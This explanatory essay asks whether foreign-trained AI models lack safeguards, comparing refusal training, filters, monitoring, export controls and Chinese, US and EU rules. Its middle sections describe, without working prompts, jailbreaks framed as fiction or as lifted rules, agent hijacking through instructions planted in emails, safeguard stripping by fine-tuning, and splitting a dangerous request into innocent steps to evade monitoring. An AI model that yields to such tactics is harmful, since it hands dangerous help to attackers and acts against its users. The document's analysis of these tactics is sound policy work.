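# Do AI models trained outside the United States lack the safety filters American developers apply?

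## The claim, and what a safety filter is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn can help people do harm, such as writing malicious software or working with dangerous microbes. Developers therefore add safeguards, popularly called "safety filters", to keep models from helping with harm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model that anyone could download, and other Chinese companies have released many more since. American officials and companies have argued that such models have fewer safeguards than American ones, or effectively none.

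The US government bases its version of the claim on its own tests. In September 2025 its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, describes the DeepSeek models as "far more susceptible" to prompts that get round a model's refusals. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded more broadly that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the only foreign models tested came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and its results are weak evidence about developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France. Most of the evidence in this debate concerns China.

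Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, makes a narrower claim. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers, and asserts that models built illicitly in this way "lack necessary safeguards". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says more cautiously that copying may reproduce a model's capabilities "without necessarily replicating" its safety measures. Independent scholars are also tentative. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, reports "some evidence" that Chinese developers may focus less on AI safety than American ones do.

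### Four claims in one

These statements bundle together four claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

- Foreign models have no safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* comes close to this version, with the finding that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. As a general claim it is easy to refute, because one model that reliably refuses something is enough. GLM-5.2 itself may qualify: in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most questions that stated a malicious purpose.
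- Foreign models have weaker safeguards. This takes a comparison, with the same requests and the same attacks on both sides. The testers also have to decide whether to compare bare models or finished products, which turns out to matter a great deal.
- Foreign models have different safeguards. Two models can refuse equally often and refuse different things. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English. Political censorship can use the same machinery as a safeguard against misuse, but it does nothing to stop a person who wants malware.
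- Foreign models have safeguards that are easier to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote of a downloadable Z.ai model that its "safeguards can be stripped away for a few thousand dollars in compute", meaning computing power. To show that nationality has anything to do with this, one would have to compare the Z.ai model with a downloadable American one.

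### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers and providers can put safeguards in four places. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a certain disease-causing microbe spread more easily between people.

The developer applies the earliest safeguard, training-data filtering, months before anyone asks the question, by removing dangerous or unlawful material from the text the model will learn from. The filtering is the same whatever the question is and whoever asks it, but it can leave the model without the knowledge to answer. If the developer took out the specialist papers on the microbe, the model may be quite willing to help and still give a vague or wrong answer. Filtering rarely removes all the relevant knowledge, though. A model can sometimes piece an answer together from harmless material, and the asker can paste a missing paper into the chat. Developers can also filter for other reasons,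 including political censorship. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that China's content restrictions shape a developer's work from the collection and cleaning of training data onwards.

The question then reaches the model, which can decline, answer in part, or steer towards something harmless. Developers produce this model-level refusal by further training the model on examples of requests it should turn down, until it is likely to refuse similar requests. The refusal depends on the text the model receives, such as the question, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has attached. The model cannot check whether the user is a virologist, and it usually has no record of what the same person asked from another account yesterday.

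Whether a model refuses depends on the text it is given, so framing matters. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking questions, but it never refused in ten tasks that had no overtly malicious framing and involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. This probably partly explains how one evaluator could see a model that refuses nothing while another saw one that refuses most things.

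The provider can run a service-level filter, which is software separate from the model, often a smaller AI model trained to recognise one kind of danger. The filter can check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. It can block either, or cut an answer off halfway. Checking the answer helps if our asker disguises the question as a scene from a novel and the model answers it, because the reply still contains instructions about a microbe, which the filter may detect.

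The filter is separate from the model, so a provider can switch it off without changing the model. CAISI uses the term "system-level safeguards". It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with the filters off to measure the most the models could do, and with them on to measure how much help the public could get.

The last safeguard is account monitoring, in which the provider tracks a customer's behaviour over days or weeks. If the customer splits the microbe question into twenty innocent-looking steps, each may pass the model and the filter, and only someone looking at all twenty has much chance of noticing. The provider can then suspend the account, demand proof of identity, or warn other companies and the authorities.

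Anthropic's search for distillers illustrates what monitoring can detect, although the company was looking for copying, not weapons. Anthropic traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the three laboratories through internet addresses, request metadata and technical traces. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. A typical prompt looked benign on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the copying. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI tell providers to look for similar signs, such as new accounts that go straight to maximum use.

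Monitoring tends to be slow, however. The laboratories had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by the time Anthropic published its findings. Users can also evade monitoring, as one reselling network did by running over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing each one that Anthropic banned.

### What a downloaded copy keeps

Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine its output for any given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but people can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed provider.

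Many people call open-weight models "open source". Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls this imprecise because the developers seldom release the training data or code. For safeguards, the weights are what matter. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use an open-weight model "however they like, including for cyber attacks".

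A downloaded copy keeps two of the four safeguards: the effects of training-data filtering, because the model never learned the missing material, and model-level refusal, which is stored in the weights. It loses the service-level filter and account monitoring, which the provider runs. If the asker runs a copy on a rented server, nobody screens the answer or reviews the account. The asker can also weaken the two remaining safeguards, because further training can supply missing knowledge or wear down the refusals. CAISI's testers only wrote prompts and did not change the weights, so CAISI treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easy they are to misuse.

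None of this depends on where the developer is based. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are American and open-weight, and a downloaded copy of one loses the same two safeguards. A company that publishes a model's weights can still protect its own service. The Next Web notes that Z.ai can guard the version of GLM-5.2 that it hosts, and a business that downloads the model can add its own filter. But when a new danger appears, the maker of a closed model can tighten safeguards for every user, while the developer of an open-weight model can't change copies that others have already downloaded.

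In practice, nationality and openness overlap heavily, which is one reason people confuse them in this debate. Meinhardt and colleagues list the 25 open-weight models ranked highest by user votes on Chatbot Arena in December 2025. Twenty-three were Chinese, one was from Mistral and one was from OpenAI. The best-known American models are closed. The overlap also affects testing. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models as someone would run them from a download, with no service-level filter, but tested the closed American models with their filters on. It warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

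### What testers count

The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. A lower rate means stronger safeguards. Some testers instead report the refusal rate, the share that the model declines. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also give a vague or incomplete reply. On its hacking questions, CAISI counts only replies that an AI grader scores as "fully compliant". That test has 30 requests, so one reply changes the result by more than three percentage points.

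Testers usually make each request twice, once plainly and once with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak may, for example, present the request as part of a story or tell the model that its usual rules no longer apply. The two results can differ greatly. The following figures are invented and compare two models, each given the same 100 harmful requests.

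| | Answered in full | Vague or partial | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, asked plainly | 3 | 2 | 95 |
| Model A, with its most effective jailbreak | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Model B, asked plainly | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Model B, with its most effective jailbreak | 20 | 10 | 70 |

Model A looks safer when requests are made plainly, complying with 3% of harmful ones against 10% for the other model. Under a jailbreak it looks much worse, at 80% against 20%. A press release could truthfully cite A's 3% rate, and a critic could truthfully cite its 80% rate. The plain-request rate is a fair guide to what happens when somebody asks on impulse and gives up, while the jailbreak rate is more relevant to a person willing to spend an evening looking up published jailbreaks.

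The number of jailbreaks tried also matters. CAISI tries 30 public ones on each model and reports the result for the most effective. Suppose 29 of them leave model A's compliance rate at 3% and one raises it to 80%. The average is (29 × 3 + 80) / 30, or just under 6%, but a tester who reports the maximum would publish 80% for the same model. The maximum is closer to the real danger, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works and others can copy it.

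A model can answer a question in full without being useful, so CAISI also counts how many relevant keywords a reply contains. On hacking questions, the most effective jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's replies less detailed. CAISI's biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident, wrong answer about our microbe would count against a model as much as a correct one. For long tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, CAISI records how many messages the model completes, up to 300, before it refuses or a filter blocks it. A model scores better on all these measures when it refuses, so one that refused everything would get perfect marks but be useless.

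Agent hijacking is an attack on the user of an AI agent, a model that acts for its user by, for example, reading email or running code. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker. CAISI measures hijacking by having agents work in a simulated office, planting malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and counting how often the agents carry them out.

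No leading model is immune to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others.

A model can be hard to hijack and easy to jailbreak, or the reverse, so a figure for one is weak evidence about the other. Even specialists confuse the two. Meinhardt and colleagues write that CAISI found DeepSeek's models 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking than comparable American ones, but the twelvefold figure in NIST's announcement is for hijacking.

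## What computing power abroad does and does not decide

None of these safeguards is built into a chip. An AI chip multiplies and adds numbers the same way whether they represent a cake recipe or instructions for making nerve gas. Developers run refusal training on the same chips as the rest of the training. Compute is a quantity, set by the number and speed of the chips and how long they run, so "unfiltered compute" has no technical meaning. If a model from abroad lacks safeguards, whoever trained it or whoever serves it to the public left them out.

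The word "safeguards" adds to the confusion because it has a different meaning in export policy. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) calls for "security measures and safeguards" to accompany new data centres in the Gulf, so that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia don't overtake the American lead in compute. A data centre could meet all these requirements and still host a model that refuses no requests.

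### Four developers and their chips

A 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates provides for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. An American company that trains a model there chooses the refusal training and filters, just as it would in Texas. American law still applies to the company, Emirati law applies to the building, and American export rules apply to the chips. The data centre's operator knows who its tenant is and roughly how much compute it uses, but doesn't decide which requests the model refuses. Location matters more for theft, because a stolen copy of the weights keeps no more safeguards than a downloaded one.

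A Chinese developer training at home also chooses its own safeguards, subject to Chinese law. Its chips may well be American. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has considered licences for some sales to China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions on American supply, military use, customer checks and the measured performance of the chips, but not on what a model trained on those chips should refuse.

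A chip supplier probably knows very little about what happens to its chips after delivery. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that enforcers cannot effectively track AI chips at scale, and Congress has been considering a bill that would require companies to verify where their chips are. If a supplier can't be sure which country a chip is in, it is unlikely to know what someone is training on it.

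A Chinese developer might rent American chips in a third country. A 2026 report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites press accounts that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. Alibaba reportedly trained its Qwen models in South-East Asia too. ByteDance decides what its models refuse, wherever it trains them. Malaysian law covers the data centre, Chinese law covers whatever ByteDance offers in China, and American export law covers the chips.

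A cloud provider is better placed than a chip supplier to monitor use, because it knows who pays and how much compute they use. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), providers can technically monitor what customers run but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. A provider that did could probably tell a huge training run from video streaming, but it would have to read the customer's data to find out whether the run included refusal training. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), a bill introduced in June 2026 would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to.

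The remaining case is a local developer using local chips, which for now mostly means China. American Action Forum, using Stanford's AI Index, estimates that American companies supplied the chips behind 96% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, so a developer in France or India very likely depends on American hardware. In China the main alternative is Huawei, whose Ascend 910C the House committee compares to the H100, an older Nvidia chip. A developer using the Huawei chip is subject to its own country's law and sets its own safeguards. No American supplier can see what it does, and the US government has far less to withhold from it.

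### Whether scarce compute is a reason to skip safeguards

In all four cases the developer sets the safeguards, but one that is short of chips might decide it lacks the computing power for them. Rough arithmetic suggests that most safeguards need too little computing power for a chip shortage to justify omitting them.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of one) of text. Reading text without training on it takes about two. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 trillion trillion calculations.

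- Training the model takes 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion calculations, or 6 × 10^24.
- Suppose the developer began with 30 trillion tokens and had a small AI model with 1 billion weights read all of them, looking for dangerous material. That takes 2 × 1 billion × 30 trillion calculations, or 6 × 10^22, which is 1% of the cost of training.
- Once the model is in service, it needs about 200 billion calculations per token. A service-level filter with 5 billion weights that reads every question and answer needs 10 billion, which adds 5%.

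Filtering the training data could take even less compute, because a keyword search can first set aside obviously harmless text. Chinese developers already have to screen their data for political content, so checking for dangerous biology in the same pass should add little. Refusal training also takes little compute, since it uses very few examples compared with the trillions of tokens in the main training run.

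A shortage of chips is a serious consideration only for the service-level filter. The computing it adds depends on its size relative to the model, so a filter with 25 billion weights would add 25%, not 5%, and the provider has to run it on every request for as long as the service operates. A company that already turns customers away for lack of chips has a real incentive to run a small filter or none. But much of the burden of safeguards isn't computing. Even a developer with plenty of chips needs specialists to decide what counts as dangerous and testers to attack the model, and its customers get annoyed when the model refuses an innocent request.

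### American rules on chips and the cloud

The American government came closest to regulating models through compute in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and capped how much compute most countries could import. It would also have required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, about 17 times the number used for the imaginary model above.

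The control on weights extended to some closed models that foreign companies trained abroad, on the ground that the companies used chips made with American technology. The origin of the computing power would therefore have affected who could legally receive a copy of the model, but not what the model refused. Legal summaries differ on how strict the licensing was. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) describes a presumption that the bureau would deny every application, while *The Parting Blow*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a presumption of approval for a group of allied countries and of denial elsewhere.

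The rule did not cover the weights of published open models because, according to ArentFox Schiff, American export regulations do not apply to "published" software and technology. Models derived from open ones were also exempt, with some exceptions. The rule therefore restricted the weights of closed models, which companies were already keeping secret, and would have done almost nothing about the downloadable models that dominate the present debate.

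Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but they never had to, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The bureau formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, only on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although many accounts date the rescission to May 2025.

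As of late 2026, the United States allows some chip sales to China but still bars sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell series. In January, the bureau replaced its presumption of denial for the older H200 and its equivalents with case-by-case review. A seller may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to check the chips. Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese AI companies.

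For a long time, renting was simpler because it needed no licence. The bureau said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a Malaysian data centre to access chips that nobody could lawfully ship to it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them.

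The November 2026 rule narrows this route. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. January's policy on sales to China covers chips rated below 21,000 units each, so about 570 chips at the top of that range would reach the threshold. ByteDance's reported 36,000 chips in Malaysia far exceed it.

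Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

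The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. The bureau has limited power over them because a sale to a company operating in America is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American chips comes through American data centres. ByteDance accounts for most of that, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 Blackwell chips, with an estimated range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business rather than model training. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give the bureau authority over this route as well.

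### Would fewer chips mean fewer unsafe models?

Supporters of export controls can make their case without believing in "unfiltered compute". Even if foreign developers do apply weaker safeguards, Washington can make it harder for them to train capable models, though it can't write their refusal policies. A model that can't produce a working cyberattack is little help to a hacker, whether or not it refuses. This argument applies even to a developer that doesn't care about safety. The Diffusion Rule relied on a similar argument, warning that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

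There is decent evidence that chips matter. The House committee argues that without Western equipment, restricted chips rented abroad and copied model capabilities, China "could not field a competitive AI industry". Egan reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Egan also cites research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. If that continues, a developer with an eighth of an American rival's compute could match today's American model in roughly two years. Chip controls would then delay such developers, which could give software makers time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare.

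Critics of export controls also concede little more than a delay. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers adapt to hardware limits with better algorithms, more efficient memory use and synthetic data, as DeepSeek did. American Action Forum concludes that controls can slow China's progress but should not be expected to stop it. Neither disputes that compute helps, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the delay lasts and what its downsides are.

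A more basic problem is that the controls limit a model's capability rather than improve its safeguards. They hold back a foreign model's skill at medicine as well as hacking, and when the developer catches up, its safeguards may be no better than before. Washington could in principle, for example, make a chip licence depend on safety testing of the models the buyer trains, but January's conditions include nothing like this. In 2026 the government briefly restricted foreign access to two models, partly because of a reported jailbreak, but they were made by Anthropic, an American developer.

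Chip controls may also push developers towards practices that weaken safeguards. The House committee writes that where American law constrains Chinese firms, they turn to evasion, including extracting capabilities from American models, a practice known as distillation. The committee sees this as a reason for tighter enforcement. But if distillation copies skills without safeguards, which is disputed, then chip controls help produce the kind of model that worries Washington. I would not put too much weight on this, since distillation costs little and would also tempt a company with plenty of chips.

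The link between chip shortages and open release is more speculative. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers can publish the model's weights and let other people pay to run it, but the developer's own filter and monitoring don't cover those copies. The House committee also says that chip shortages led DeepSeek, Moonshot and others to favour lightweight models, which are easier for outsiders to run. But companies also publish weights for other reasons, such as winning users, so chip shortages are at most part of the explanation.

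Tan raises a different problem with strict cloud rules. American intelligence agencies can lawfully collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so Washington may be able to see the work of a Chinese developer that rents from one. Strict rules could end that. They could also lead data-centre owners in South-East Asia to buy Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although China currently has few to spare for export. More developers would then be training on hardware that no American company supplies, where Washington is least able to see or influence their work.

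## What developers must filter in China, the United States and Europe

Chinese regulators specify how much unlawful material a source of training data may contain and how often a model must refuse. American states and the European Union instead require the largest developers to assess catastrophic dangers and explain how they manage them. A company that offered the public a chatbot with no safeguards would therefore break the rules in China but might not in the United States. But the Chinese rules concentrate on politics and social order, and barely cover weapons or hacking.

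### China's rules for public services

China's basic rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 2023. They ban content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, along with "fake and harmful information". A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. If it finds a customer using the service for illegal activities, it must take measures such as a warning or suspension, keep records and report the case.

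Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. Penalties under China's binding technology laws include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, according to a guide to Chinese regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

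Refusal rates and other numerical tests are set out in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), rather than in the Measures. The standard took effect in November 2025 and succeeded a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. It is formally a recommendation, but the Future of Life Institute notes that regulators use it to judge whether companies comply with the binding rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it.

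The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight come under "socialist core values". They include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information and anything else that Chinese law prohibits.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
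- Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers from services with special safety needs, such as medical information.

In China, safeguards begin with the training data. Before collecting text from a website or dataset, a developer has to check a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection, and it still has to filter the data from sources that pass. An assessor who then reads at least 4,000 items by hand should find at least 96% of them clean, and an automated check of at least a tenth of the data should find at least 98% clean.

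The developer also needs three sets of test questions, which it has to update every month.

| Question set | Minimum size | What it has to cover | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 risks in the first two groups | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | China's political system, history and culture, as well as subjects such as gender and health | The model refuses no more than 5% |

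Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal sets, so a model could answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. The third set prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything or avoids Chinese politics altogether.

The 90% mark applies to what the model itself produces, before other software processes it, so a company can't meet it by adding a service-level filter to a model that freely produces banned content. Providers must also screen what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter banned material. Together, these provisions call for all four kinds of safeguard: training-data filtering, model-level refusal, service-level filters and account monitoring.

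Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

### What the Chinese tests leave out

The requirements focus mostly on politics and discrimination. The general test needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, or 850 in total, but only 20 on each of the other 14, or 280 in total. The set of questions to refuse has to cover only those 17 risks. Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, with at least 200 for each "core values" risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content.

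The 31 risks do not include biological weapons, chemical weapons or malicious software. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told providers to pay attention to all three, and to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it set no test for any of these dangers. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

This doesn't make such help lawful. An assessor could reasonably classify a request for a more contagious microbe under terrorism, national security or danger to health, which are all listed. But a developer could meet every minimum without writing a single question about microbes or malware. Passing is therefore good evidence that a model avoids forbidden political content, but weak evidence that it would refuse to help with an attack.

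### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

The best evidence on political filtering is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a peer-reviewed comparison of how four Chinese models and five American ones answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each model the questions in up to 100 separate conversations, in random order, and counted a short reply containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal.

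When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

The difference in accuracy was less consistent. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range at about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Counting refusals misses answers like this and the Chinese government narratives that CAISI found in DeepSeek's replies.

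Chinese models may refuse questions because their developers restricted them deliberately or because they learned from a censored internet. Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. If censored training data were the whole explanation, a Chinese model should refuse far more often in Chinese, because much of the Chinese text it learned from had already passed through government censorship. Refusals were more common in Chinese, but the gap between the two languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so training data is unlikely to be the only cause.

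The test isn't conclusive, because the same weights handle both languages and behavior learned from Chinese text can carry over into English. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model, since language made a large difference in CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking.

Deliberate restriction is probably the main cause of the refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that they have not shown that regulation caused them. The difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or poor engineering is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, although its academic origins may also explain why it refused less. Missing training data would more likely produce a wrong answer than an apology.

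The study has other limits. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and the comparison group includes only American models, so the results don't cover Mistral. Pan and Xu reached the models through programming interfaces, so a refusal could have come from the model or from a provider's filter.

Text censored in China can also affect models made in other countries. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of this bias in every model it covered. Fortune (2026) describes research on Chinese media content in CulturaX, an open dataset for training AI models, but notes that there is no evidence that Beijing has deliberately manipulated the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

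How much a model filters one subject reveals little about how much it filters another. DeepSeek's model refused more than a third of the political questions, yet NIST described the company's models as far easier to jailbreak than American ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none of the political questions, although OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with weapons. Testing only political questions would therefore suggest that the Chinese models had the stronger safeguards.

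### Whether Chinese rules follow the weights abroad

China's Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The Measures therefore do not appear to cover publishing weights for users abroad, or a chatbot that a company in Texas builds from those weights. This scope is narrower than Pan and Xu's description of the Measures as requiring government approval of all Chinese models before release.

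Webster writes that Beijing certainly has the power to stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights, and infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

The rules can also affect foreign users indirectly. A developer that wants to offer the same model in China has to train it to meet the standard, and trained refusals are stored in the weights. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built in when their developers release them. Someone who downloads such a model in Europe may therefore find it reluctant to discuss a dissident. The service in China also screens users, including for malware, and suspends accounts, but these controls do not apply to downloaded copies.

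A developer could avoid exporting its political restrictions by training a separate version for foreign users. There are hints that Chinese companies adapt models to their audience. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models portrayed 3,991 political figures and found a division between Chinese models focused on the domestic market and those focused on international users.

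### American companies choose, and states make them publish

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safeguards, though Congress is considering several bills. Governor Gavin Newsom mentioned this gap when he signed California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If ChatGPT or Claude declines to explain how to make a microbe more contagious, that is mainly because OpenAI or Anthropic chose to have it decline. Companies do have legal reasons to be careful, including a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so developers can't rely on it to learn in advance which filter to use.

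Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) makes some of this less voluntary. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they test for and reduce catastrophic risk and how they protect unreleased model weights. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part. Any developer above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15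 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. China's standard omits most of these dangers. California's definition may not cover a hacker who closely directs a model through an attack, because the clause on cyberattacks applies only to what the model does without meaningful oversight.

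SB 53 doesn't require any particular filter, but it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework commits it to screening answers about biology, quietly switching that filter off breaks the law. Developers can weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The California law's definition of a developer isn't restricted to American companies. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so a Chinese company that published the weights of a sufficiently large model would in principle have the same duties as an American one. The state would probably struggle to enforce them against a company that does no business there.

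Like California, New York will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents but will let them choose their own safeguards. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has added a requirement that large developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

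### Europe's duties and the open-source exemption

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Its basic transparency duties require developers to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties do not require developers to prevent a model from helping someone make a weapon.

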